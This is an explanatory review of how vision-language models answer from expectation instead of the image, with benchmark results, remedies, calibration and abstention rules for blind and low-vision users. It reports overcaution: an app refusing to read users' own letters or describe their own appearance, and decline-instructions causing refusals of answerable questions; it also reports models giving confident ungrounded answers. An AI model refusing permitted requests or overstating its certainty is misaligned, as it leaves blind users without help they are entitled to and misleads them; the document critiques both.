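When asked to count parts of a familiar thing, models often give the usual number instead of the number in the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on slightly altered images of well-known things, such as an animal with an extra leg, a sports logo with a fourth stripe and a chessboard with a row missing. All five models counted perfectly on the unaltered images. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number. Accuracy was about 2% for animals with an extra leg. GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed the same tendency.

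The models had apparently received the information they needed, because a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the visual encoders' output could tell the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy. The background also contributed to the errors. When the researchers removed it, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the usual number fell from 76% to 35%.

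Some of these errors came from expectations set by the rest of the image, rather than from world knowledge. In one task, the researchers drew grids of dice-like cells or tally marks and changed a single cell. No model could have learned these grids beforehand, yet over half of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Someone who photographs a row of similar tins to find the odd one out might run into this problem.

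*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and more natural pictures. It uses 554 pairs of images that differ in the number of one visible part, such as a rabbit's ears. People who saw each image for a few seconds got 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers on altered images, 77% gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on normal images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, less than two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

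The models gave the usual number more often when the edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added one (22% to 36%). This difference may matter in practice because a blind person is more likely to ask whether a shirt is missing a button than whether it has an extra one.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the models' accuracy and errors stayed about the same. The models evidently recognized the parrot in the picture and then gave the number of parts a parrot usually has. Users therefore can't avoid the problem by leaving out the object's name, for example by asking "What colour is this?" about a banana.

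Models can get even colours wrong in strange scenes. ContraSense, a benchmark Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, uses AI-generated images of scenes that violate common sense, such as a purple lion or a boat in a bathroom. Most of the eight models scored around 30% on colour questions whose true answers went against expectation. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4.1 scored 35%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 46%.

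*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench, a set of 4,500 questions about scenes that are unusual but possible, which makes it harder to dismiss as artificial than tests with purple lions. Some of the pictures are real photos, and image generators made the rest. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114, the correct result. A model could make the same mistake when reading a hand-corrected bill.

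Ma and colleagues also measured each model's own prior instead of assuming that all models share one. They asked every question without the image and then again with it. When the image showed that the first answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 still kept it 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. The open models ranged from 30% to 72%. These errors were most common when the image conflicted with scientific or mathematical knowledge and least common when the conflict involved physical properties.

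### Why the results differ

The table gives the accuracy each study measured on images that contradict expectation.

| Study | What the question asked for | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lietzow and colleagues | Colour of the object "here" | One recoloured object on white | 86% or more |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Colour of "this" object | One recoloured object on white | 82–84% |
| Ma and colleagues | Mixed, four options | Unusual but possible scenes | 21–70% |
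| Alzahrani and colleagues | Number of parts, four options | Generated photos with one edit | 49.5% on average |
| Lin and colleagues | Colour, five options | Generated scenes that violate common sense | 27–46% |
| Vo and colleagues | Number of parts or elements | Altered animals, logos, flags, boards and grids | 14–20% |

The choice of models can't explain the whole range. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named at least 86% of the visible colours correctly in Lietzow and colleagues' test but only 46% in Lin and colleagues' test. Its ability to recognize colours hardly changed between the two, so the difference must come mostly from the images and the questions. The generated scenes contain at least two objects, and a model has to match each colour to the right one. The words "this" and "here" in a question also direct a model to the picture.

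Scoring may account for some of the gap. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a recognizable option letter as option A, and most of their models favoured A and C over the last option regardless of the question. A low score on that test is therefore partly due to format, and it does not show that blind users get the wrong colour 70% of the time. In the 2024 diary study, GPT-4o correctly answered 77% of questions about visual features such as colour, though the researchers did not record how many of those objects had an unexpected colour.

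Counting is harder than naming a colour because a model has to find every part and keep them separate, whereas a colour usually fills a large area. But most of the wrong answers were the usual number, and difficulty alone would have produced a range of wrong numbers.

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models rely less on priors. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two models gave the usual number more often than smaller ones. In the newer *CounterCount* test, larger models did better in every family except Gemma 3. The summary of *Seeing is Believing* states that reliance on priors does not improve with scale, but its results mostly show larger models relying on them less. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for instance, the smallest model kept its prior answer 63% of the time and the largest 37%. Greater size appears to help with most of these tasks but does not solve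 the problem.

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026 or used photos taken by blind people. Such photos could lead to more or fewer of these errors. Everyday photos contain fewer oddities than a set of counterfactual images, but they are often darker and blurrier, which makes a model rely more on its prior.

### Do priors do more good than harm?

Priors do improve accuracy on average. Most bananas, for example, are yellow. If a lamp gives everything an orange tint, knowing what things usually look like helps a model correct for it, and sighted people do much the same. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, the strongest blur reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that stayed the same at every level of blur were 93.3% correct.

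Bayes' rule supports this objection only if the prior matches the cases that people actually ask about. If photos taken in dim light indicate a banana's true colour three times out of four, a model with a prior of 0.9 for yellow will always answer "yellow" in that light, because the photo is never strong enough evidence to change its answer. A model that has no prior and goes by the photo will be right three times out of four.

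| Share of green bananas among those the user asks about | Accuracy with the strong prior | Accuracy going by the dim photo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

For bananas picked at random, the prior raises accuracy by 15 points. If half the bananas people ask about are green, it lowers accuracy by 25 points. If a quarter of them are green, it has no effect on accuracy.

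Someone who asks what colour a banana is probably wants to know whether it is ripe, and asks because it may not be. Participants in the diary study were in the same position when they asked whether pomegranates were ripe or a sausage was cooked. A person who asks whether two dark socks match also has a reason to think they might not. The app's false assurance that a piece of cheese had no mould is consistent with answering from expectation, since most photographed cheese has none, but the study doesn't establish why the app made that mistake.

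Nobody seems to have measured how often the unusual answer is the true one in such questions, so it is unclear which side of the break-even point they fall on. A second reply to the objection doesn't depend on that number. Blind people already know that bananas are usually yellow, so if a system would answer "yellow" whatever the photo showed, they learn nothing from its answer, even when it is correct. They also get the false impression that the system has checked the banana.

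The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, which average accuracy would not show. If most packs of a drug contain 200 mg tablets, a model that assumes the usual dose when the photo is poor will be right for most customers but wrong every time for a patient who takes the 400 mg version.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a better photo. In the banana example, switching on the lamp helps more than any change to the model could, because it gives the model new information. The other remedies only change how a model uses the information it already has.

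The easiest of these to apply is an instruction. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Ma and colleagues told an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to focus on the image, and the rate at which it kept its prior answer fell from 42.7% to 40.6%. An app developer could add such an instruction in minutes, but it leaves most of the errors in place.

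Asking a model to reason before it answers has mixed effects. In the test by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with step-by-step reasoning, keeping its prior answer 47.7% of the time. In the *CounterCount* experiments, the built-in reasoning modes of four models raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Vo and colleagues observed that counting accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then declined. One possible explanation is that written reasoning leads a model to use more of its prior knowledge about the object, which helps only if it also uses the image again.

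Worked examples produced the largest gains of any prompt-only method. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) put 16 worked examples before each question, each with an image, a question and the right answer. Where possible, they used equal numbers of altered and normal images. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 points on counterfactual images and by 2.9 points on normal ones. For colour alone, the gain on counterfactual images was 18.9 points.

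Smaller models benefited much less. The gain for colour was 15.3 points for the model with 32 billion parameters, 6.7 for the one with 8 billion and 0.3 for the one with 4 billion. This is a drawback for apps that run on the phone, which need small models.

Vo and colleagues had found that examples did not help, and that some models' answers included doubts about whether the examples were valid. They used different models and a different selection of examples, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, examples did not reliably improve models' counts of 8 to 16 simple shapes, for which no usual number exists. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, without teaching it a new one.

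The examples in the study came from the same task as the question, but nobody can know in advance whether an app's user will ask about a colour or a dose. Sixteen extra images also take up memory and delay the reply.

Examples may also reduce accuracy on normal objects. A prompt in which half of the objects are abnormal in effect raises the model's expectation of abnormal objects. If this reduced the prior for a yellow banana from 0.9 to 0.5, the model would correctly call the green banana green in dim light. But it would also call a yellow banana green whenever the dim photo made it look green, which in the example above happens one time in four. In the counting results, the accuracy of the two largest models on normal images fell by 6 to 7 points, which may reflect this trade-off.

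Another approach is to remove whatever triggers the expectation. Vo and colleagues more than doubled accuracy by removing the background. Alzahrani and colleagues gained only 4.3 points by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, perhaps because a leg or a feather is enough to identify the animal. Wang and colleagues found the visual tokens that carried the object's identity, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model wrote its answer. This improved colour naming by 15.0 points in one model and 9.2 in another. All these methods require someone to know which part of the picture matters for the question. If the user wants to know whether a banana is ripe, the system also has to retain the information that it is a banana.

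Developers with access to a model's internal workings can adjust them directly. Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal state for "this" questions and for "most" questions, and added it while the model was answering. Among colour questions that the models had originally got wrong, this changed 92.5% of answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. Simpler interventions have achieved less. Strengthening attention to the relevant region gained 3.3 points in the *CounterCount* test, and strengthening attention to the whole image made almost no difference in Ma and colleagues' test. No such adjustment can restore colour that the camera didn't record, and making a model rely on a dark photo as if it were clear will also amplify the photo's errors.

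Training can change a model more permanently. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that its method made three models depend more on fine visual detail than other forms of training did, but the tests used charts and computer-drawn shapes. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of rare but real situations that contradict its strongest priors. The share of questions on which it kept its prior answer fell from 42.7% to 35.1%.

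A competing training method called Post-hoc reduced that share further, to 32.1%, but it also raised the number of questions the model could answer correctly without the image from 147 to 385 of 4,500. The right answers in this benchmark are the unusual ones, so the model had apparently learned to expect unusual answers, and it might call a yellow banana green in a real kitchen. Part of its improvement apparently came from this new prior instead of closer use of the image.

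## When a system should answer, warn or decline

Turning on a lamp can improve an answer more than retraining the model can, but people who can't see their photo often don't know it is too dark. The system has to assess the photo's quality for them, then decide whether to answer, answer with a warning or decline.

### What poor photos do to accuracy

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with written labels and that developers have built into many other systems. On average, CLIP's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web.

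Photo quality was only part of the reason. CLIP also did badly on guide canes, braille displays and similar objects, which its training captions rarely mention. To separate the causes, Massiceti and colleagues estimated how much each fault lowered accuracy with everything else held constant. They used frames from ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind people made of their belongings, and a set of VizWiz photos.

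| Fault in the picture | Points lost, ORBIT | Points lost, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Unusual angle or rotation | 9 | 8 |
| Object partly covered | 9 | 14 |
| Too dark or too bright | 23 | 8 |

The two columns differ so much that no single figure for how much blur or bad light lowers accuracy would be reliable. In ORBIT, accuracy was even higher on badly framed pictures. The participants had started each video with the phone close to the object, so these pictures tended to be close-ups, which are easier to recognize.

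Newer models do very well on clear photos but are still much less accurate on poor ones. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) selected 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products and asked four models to describe them. A description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions.

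| Model | Clear photos | One fault | Several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 82.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 78.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 55.7 | 36.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 |

The researchers dropped every picture in which they could not identify the product themselves, so sighted people could identify the product even in the poor photos where the models failed. Blind users also take many photos that nobody can read, so accuracy across all their photos would be lower. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging, which found that only 46% were legible.

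One photo showed a box of Sprite Zero with most of the brand name out of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. None mentioned that the brand name was cut off. The prompt's instruction to avoid vague language may have contributed to this.

### A bad photo, a missing fact or an unsure model

A system that can't answer should explain why instead of only saying "I can't tell", because the user's next step depends on the reason. The photo may be sharp but show the wrong side of a box, or the model may be unsure about a photo that any sighted person could read.

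| Problem | Example | A more useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The photo is bad | Glare covers the strength on a medicine box | "Light is reflecting off the lower half of the label. Tilt the box away from the lamp and take another photo." |
| The photo is good but lacks the answer | The strength is printed on another side | "This side gives the brand but not the strength. Turn the box over." |
| The model is unsure | A clear photo of a handwritten label | "The name looks like Anna or Anya. Another photo may not help." |

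In tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, a model answered "Amazon" to a question about a video of a parcel, but the video lacked the information needed to answer. Asking for a sharper picture of the same view would have wasted the user's time.

Current apps give some guidance, but users often can't act on it. In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI to describe images. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. On average, respondents rated their confidence that they knew why an app had rejected a photo at only 2.4 out of 5. One respondent, noting that many users have been blind since birth, wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

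Seeing AI beeps to help users move a product or its barcode into view. Fourteen respondents liked this feature, but 27 had mixed or bad experiences. Some complained that it made them fit a whole object into the picture when they wanted to know about only a small part. Be My AI comments on a photo after the user takes it, and 26 of 47 respondents found this helpful. Participants in the 2024 diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted instructions they could follow by touch. If a receipt was upside down, the app might tell them to hold the phone still and turn the receipt.

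A small change in framing can determine whether a model identifies a product. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a photo that was blurred, turned sideways and missing half of the first letter. Three of the four succeeded with a second photo that had the same blur and rotation but showed the whole "M".

But the first photo also showed the rest of the label, so a person could have read it without a second one. Calling such a photo "bad" makes the user do extra work because of a weakness in the model. Garg and colleagues argue that developers should improve the models first, partly because some blind people also have disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone still. Most respondents already needed two or three photos per product. After a second failed attempt, a system should probably report what it could read and stop asking for more photos.

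A system could often give a partial answer on the first attempt. Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention, in which a system gives the details it is sure of and leaves out the rest. When shown a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans, Llama got the brand right but described the contents as tomato soup. With partial abstention, it would tell the user that this is a Great Value can whose contents it can't read, and the user could decide whether to take another photo.

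### How sure is sure enough

The earlier rule for acting on an unchecked answer also applies to a system deciding whether to give one. Let $b$ be the benefit of a right answer, $c$ the cost of a wrong one and $p$ now the probability of being right, with declining counted as zero. The system should answer only if

$$pb - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If someone wants to know which soft drink is in a can, a wrong answer may do about as much harm as a right answer does good. Then $c = b$ and the threshold is 0.5, so the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a medicine where a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, $c = 99b$ and the threshold is 0.99. The medicine example is realistic, since 39 of the 86 people in the survey said they mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medication label.

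The results for product photos show how the rule might work. GPT-4.1 was right about 98.5% of the clear photos, so answering was worthwhile if the harm from a mistake was up to about 65 times the benefit of a right answer. For photos with faults, its overall accuracy was 74.9%, and answering was worthwhile only if the harm was up to about three times the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the system should answer from a clear photo and ask for another if the first has faults. This crude check would prevent many errors, but an app would have to detect the faults automatically. In this study, people identified them.

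The system usually has no information about how much harm a wrong answer would do. An answer about what is in a can is worth giving at 50% confidence to someone who is just thirsty, but perhaps only at 90% to someone with diabetes who must avoid sugar. If the system declines whenever its confidence is below 90%, it withholds useful answers from the thirsty user. If it answers with a warning that it is about 80% sure, the thirsty user can drink and the user with diabetes can ask someone. This is the main argument for warnings, and it depends on such answers being right about 80% of the time.

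### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. To measure it, evaluators collect the answers the system gave with, say, 90% confidence and count how many were right. If only 70% were right, the system is overconfident, and a user who requires 90% confidence before acting will act on answers that are much less reliable than they expect.

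Calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under the rule above, it would answer every question about soft drinks and none about the medicine.

A system's confidence can be calibrated even when its answers aren't grounded in the image. If 90% of the bananas people photograph are yellow, a system could ignore every photo, answer "yellow" with 90% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. If half of the bananas in blind users' photos were green, the same system would be overconfident for them. Developers therefore need to measure calibration on questions and photos from the people who will use the system.

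Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured how well models could identify which of their answers were right. They used coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold generally lowers both.

They compared three ways of estimating confidence. The simplest used the probability the model assigned to its top answer. The second adjusted these probabilities to improve calibration. The third used a selector, a small separate network trained to predict from the image, question and answer whether the answer was right. The table gives the coverage of their most accurate model, in percent, and the highest coverage it could reach if it were known exactly which of its answers were right.

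| Error rate allowed | Top probability | Adjusted probability | Selector | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| 5% | 34.1 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 71.9 |
| 10% | 54.0 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 77.8 |
| 20% | 82.3 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 87.5 |

The model's accuracy was 70% when it answered every question. To limit errors to 1% of its answers, it had to decline 93% of the questions when it relied on the probability of its top answer, and 84% even with the selector. The method of estimating confidence made a large difference at this limit, but little difference when 20% of answers could be wrong. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better judgement about when to answer. Another model, ViLBERT, was 2.5 points less accurate overall but answered slightly more questions at the 1% limit when both models relied on the probability of their top answer.

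The selector also needed information from both the image and the question. In a separate test, a version that used only the question could answer 0.02% of questions at 1% risk, and one that used only the image could answer none.

The models dated from 2022 or earlier, and the images were ordinary ones from a standard dataset. Current models are far more accurate, so they would answer more questions at the same risk, but that doesn't mean they are equally good at detecting their remaining errors.

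### Scoring the diary study's app

Coverage and risk are hard to compare when one system has more of both. Whitehead and colleagues therefore combined them in a single score with a penalty $c$ for wrong answers:

$$\Phi_c = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy of the answer (up to 1)} & \text{if it is at least partly right} \\ -c & \text{if it is entirely wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the system declines} \end{cases}$$

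The final score is the average over all questions. Since a fully correct answer earns 1, a penalty of $c$ corresponds to a confidence threshold of $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. Without the option to decline, the most accurate model scored 0.48 at a penalty of 1 and −1.53 at a penalty of 10. With the selector, it scored 0.55 at a penalty of 1 by answering 79% of the questions, and 0.26 at a penalty of 10 by answering 40%. At a penalty of 100, it answered only 11% and scored 0.08.

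The same calculation works for the app in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. Of its replies to 549 answerable questions, 346 were right or merely incomplete, 122 contained something false and 81 gave no answer. The score per question is

$$\frac{346 - 122c}{549}$$

The app scored +0.41 at a penalty of 1 and −1.59 at a penalty of 10. Its score reaches zero at a penalty of about 2.8, which matches the earlier calculation. A system that never answered would score 0, so the app was worse than no answer for questions where a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. For text questions alone, it scored +0.06 at a penalty of 1 and −3.05 at a penalty of 10.

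This version is stricter than the original, which penalizes only answers that are entirely wrong. The 122 penalized answers include 43 that mixed true and false information. If each of those earned half a point instead of a penalty, the score at a penalty of 10 would be −0.77 and the break-even penalty would be about 4.7. The strict version seems fairer to blind users, who may be unable to tell which part of a cooking instruction is false. But it gives full marks to 35 incomplete answers and leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photos, where any definite answer would have been a guess.

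If the app had declined exactly the questions it got wrong, it would have scored 0.63 at any penalty, without reading any more labels correctly. At a penalty of 10, better judgement about when to answer could therefore have added about 2.2 points per question, nearly as much as the roughly 2.4 points from answering those 122 questions correctly.

### What models do with unanswerable questions

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models decline when they should. It used 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of which the original crowd workers had judged unanswerable. Six models and 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people wrote full-sentence answers. The resulting dataset is called VizWiz-LF.

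Most models gave answers even when a question was unanswerable. 87% of Gemini's and LLaVA's replies to such questions contained an answer, as did 90% of InstructBLIP's. Some of these were tentative guesses, such as a remark that the colour suggested pasta sauce. The human experts also offered an answer 62% of the time, but they often added that they could not be certain. Only 14% of Gemini's replies to unanswerable questions included a statement that it could not answer.

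The researchers then added an instruction to decline if a question was unanswerable, for example because the image was blurry. The table shows how often each model declined with and without this instruction. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the precision and recall that Huh and colleagues report.

| Who answered | Declined unanswerable questions | With instruction | Declined answerable questions | With instruction |
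|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 57% | – | 16% | – |
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 32% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |

The instruction made every model decline more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. It stopped about 138 of LLaVA's groundless answers and added about 65 refusals of answerable questions, which is worthwhile unless an unnecessary refusal does more than twice as much harm as a groundless answer. GPT-4V already declined often, and the instruction stopped only about 14 of its groundless answers while adding about 37 unnecessary refusals. An app developer who copied the instruction from one model to the other could therefore make the app worse.

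People sometimes disagree about whether a question can be answered. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd workers had labelled unanswerable, and declined 61 of the other 370. Some of the models' supposedly groundless answers may therefore have been right, and a model could match every label and still misjudge some questions. All six models are also old, so the results are better evidence about the trade-off than about how often a current app would decline.

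Huh and colleagues also asked 20 blind and low-vision people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. The participants found all three sources highly plausible. In interviews, they said they trusted Gemini's answers despite their brevity, because GPT-4V and the experts expressed uncertainty so often. Sighted people who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct. Users can therefore trust a less accurate system more because it expresses uncertainty less often.

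The participants found GPT-4V's frequent comments about blurry photos repetitive, except when the comments explained why it couldn't answer. A warning is probably most useful when it affects what the user should do next. Someone who asks for the dose on a medicine box needs to know if blur has hidden it, but someone who asks only for the box's colour does not.

### Where a confidence estimate can come from

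The obvious measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to the tokens that carry the answer, which requires no extra training or computing. But "soda" and "soft drink" split the probability even though either would be right, so a model can seem unsure only because the answer can be worded in several ways. Whitehead and colleagues found that their selector accepted correct answers of this kind that selection by top probability had rejected.

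The opposite error is more dangerous. In the earlier banana example, the model was 75% sure of "yellow" in dim light but 90% sure when the photo held no colour information at all. A confidence threshold of 80% would block the answer from the dim photo and allow the one from the photo without colour information.

A system can also state its confidence in words. Some participants in the diary study wanted this, and one suggested the app say that it couldn't be too sure but that something was "probably" the case. But models generate such phrases the same way they generate the rest of the answer, so the phrases may not match the models' internal probabilities. Garg and colleagues, reviewing other research, warn that current models have difficulty expressing uncertainty in words. They can sound certain when their confidence is low and hedge when their answers are right.

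A third way to judge whether an answer is reliable is to have the system answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. If five attempts at reading a label give 100 mg, 200 mg, 200 mg, 400 mg and 100 mg, the system should not report any of them as fact. According to Garg and colleagues, related consistency checks have worked well for questions about text, but image descriptions are harder to check because one description can be partly right. For these, a system could compare the samples detail by detail, keeping the brand if all five agree on it and leaving out the dose.

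Sampling several answers takes more computing than reading token probabilities and has the same weakness. A model that gives "yellow" a 90% probability from a useless photo will answer "yellow" in about nine samples out of ten. Comparing samples can show that a model's answers vary, but not that a consistent answer comes from the model's prior rather than the image. To detect that, developers need to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes.

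### When correcting for priors suppresses "I don't know"

Visual contrastive decoding is one way to reduce the influence of priors while the model is answering. The system scores each possible next word twice, once with the real photo and once with a distorted copy, and favours words that score higher with the real photo. If "yellow" is just as probable when the photo is unrecognizable, it probably comes from the prior.

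*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that this method almost eliminates refusals. Nine open models using its standard form declined only three times in 21,816 responses about photos of food. One reason is that the method first discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In a sample of these photos, the word for declining never passed this filter unless the prompt told the model to decline when unsure, and then it passed about a third of the time.

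Adding the instruction to both copies of the prompt creates a second problem. A distorted photo makes a model more likely to decline, so the instruction usually has a stronger effect in that copy, and the method subtracts that effect. Suppose the instruction raises the score of "unknown", relative to a wrong answer, by 2 with the real photo and by 3 with the distorted one. At the standard setting, the method doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which leaves an increase of only 1.

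Putting the instruction only with the real photo leaves an advantage of 4, which is too much. One model that used this version declined about three quarters of all the food questions, many of them without good reason. The solution of Zhang and colleagues is to compute the contrast between the two photos without the instruction, then add it to the scores for the real photo with the instruction:

$$s = s_{\text{real, instructed}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{distorted}})$$

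Here $s$ is a word's score (the logarithm of its probability) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the instruction now has its original effect of 2 for any $\alpha$.

They tested the method on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable, with a measure that credits both right answers and justified refusals. On this measure, two versions of the method beat the best existing alternative for each of the nine models, by 7.4 and 8.4 points on average. Both versions also scored higher than standard contrastive decoding on Whitehead and colleagues' penalized score, at penalties of 1, 10 and 100. The second result is more convincing for assistive use because the first measure gives a justified refusal the same credit as a right answer, even though a refusal leaves the user's question unanswered.

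The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to a model's token scores, which a developer who can only send questions to a commercial model may not have. It also runs the model three times for each word. It still depends on how strongly the model responds to the instruction, and one of the nine models, Gemma-3, responded very weakly.

### The cost of declining too often

The threshold rule above treats a refusal as costless. In practice, the user may have to take more photos or show a bank statement to a neighbour. If a refusal costs the user $d$, the system should answer when

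$$p > \frac{c-d}{b+c}$$

If a refusal carries a penalty of 0.5, the threshold for the soft drink ($b = c = 1$) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the threshold for the medicine ($b = 1$, $c = 99$) falls only from 0.99 to 0.985. The penalty therefore justifies answering more everyday questions, perhaps with a warning, but does little to justify guessing at doses.

Many refusals are unrelated to how likely the answer is to be right. In the diary study, the app refused to read text that the model treated as sensitive, and it declined 15 questions about the identity of people or objects. It repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, although two others got descriptions of their own appearance. Sensitive content appeared in 91 of the 551 diary entries, so such refusals affect an important part of everyday use.

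A bystander in a photo hasn't agreed to let an app identify them, and a guess about someone's gender may be wrong or unwelcome. These are reasons for caution, but they apply more strongly to naming a stranger than to describing what any sighted person in the room can see. They hardly apply when users ask about their own appearance.

The case for refusing to read a user's own letter is even weaker. By the time the model refuses, the photo is already on the company's server, so the refusal doesn't protect the user's privacy from the company. It may instead force the user to show the letter to another person. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 48 of 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss private matters with people. More respondents preferred human help when their main concern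 was the security of their data, so users should be able to choose between AI and human help.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend warning users about sensitive content without blocking access to it. For example, an app could tell the user that an address is visible and explain how to move the camera if they want to leave it out. If a system refuses because of a policy, it should say so. Otherwise, a blind user may assume the photo was blurry and keep retaking photos of a letter that the app won't read.

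## What an explanation can and cannot do for a listener who cannot see

Refusals and answers are both easier to act on if the system gives a reason. Someone who asks what colour a banana is and hears only "yellow" can't tell what the answer is based on. "Yellow, because bananas are yellow" would show that the system hasn't used the photo and that its answer is no more reliable than the listener's own guess. "Yellow, because the skin in the centre of the photo is yellow" would deserve more trust, provided the model actually used that part of the photo.

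A model's explanation can sound good whether or not it reflects the model's real reasons, and a blind listener can rarely tell the difference. But the listener can sometimes check a fact that the explanation mentions, and such a fact is useful however the model arrived at its answer.

### Forms of explanation

People without sight cannot use heatmaps or the boxes that some systems draw around the objects they detect. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize these methods in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* for excluding the people who rely most on AI to describe the world to them. Someone with low vision may be able to see a thick box on an enlarged photo, but perhaps not read the small print inside it.

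A developer could describe a heatmap in speech, for example "the answer depended mostly on the lower half of the label". This would tell the user which region mattered but not what the model read there, and a model can misread digits even when it uses the right ones.

The other forms work without sight, but each has its own weakness.

| Form | Example | What a blind user can do with it | Main weakness |
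|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or box | A red patch over part of a label | Nothing | It requires sight |
| Spoken reason | "It looks ripe because the skin is evenly yellow." | Ask about the skin | It may not be the real reason |
| Exact text and its position | "Under the brand name it reads 'Best before 12 March'." | Compare the date with what they know | A misread digit sounds just as convincing |
| Report on the photo | "Glare covers the lower half of the label." | Take another photo | It may blame the photo for the model's mistake |
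| Confidence | "I'm about 70% sure." | Decide whether to ask someone | It helps only if it is calibrated |

A user can often check more when given the exact text than when given only a conclusion. In the study of Be My AI by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues at the University of Maryland, a participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the app answered "February 2024". She knew the salad couldn't be that old. If the app had said only that the salad was out of date, she might have thrown it away.

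Positions are useful only if the listener knows where they are measured from. Be My AI tended to give positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which participants found hard to act on. Some preferred directions relative to their own hand, and others preferred them relative to a familiar object such as a laptop. One participant photographed her hand touching a bottle and asked whether to move it left, right, up or down. After another told the app that she was blind and couldn't see what the photo framed, it described where nearby objects were in relation to the one she wanted.

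### How much explanation people want to hear

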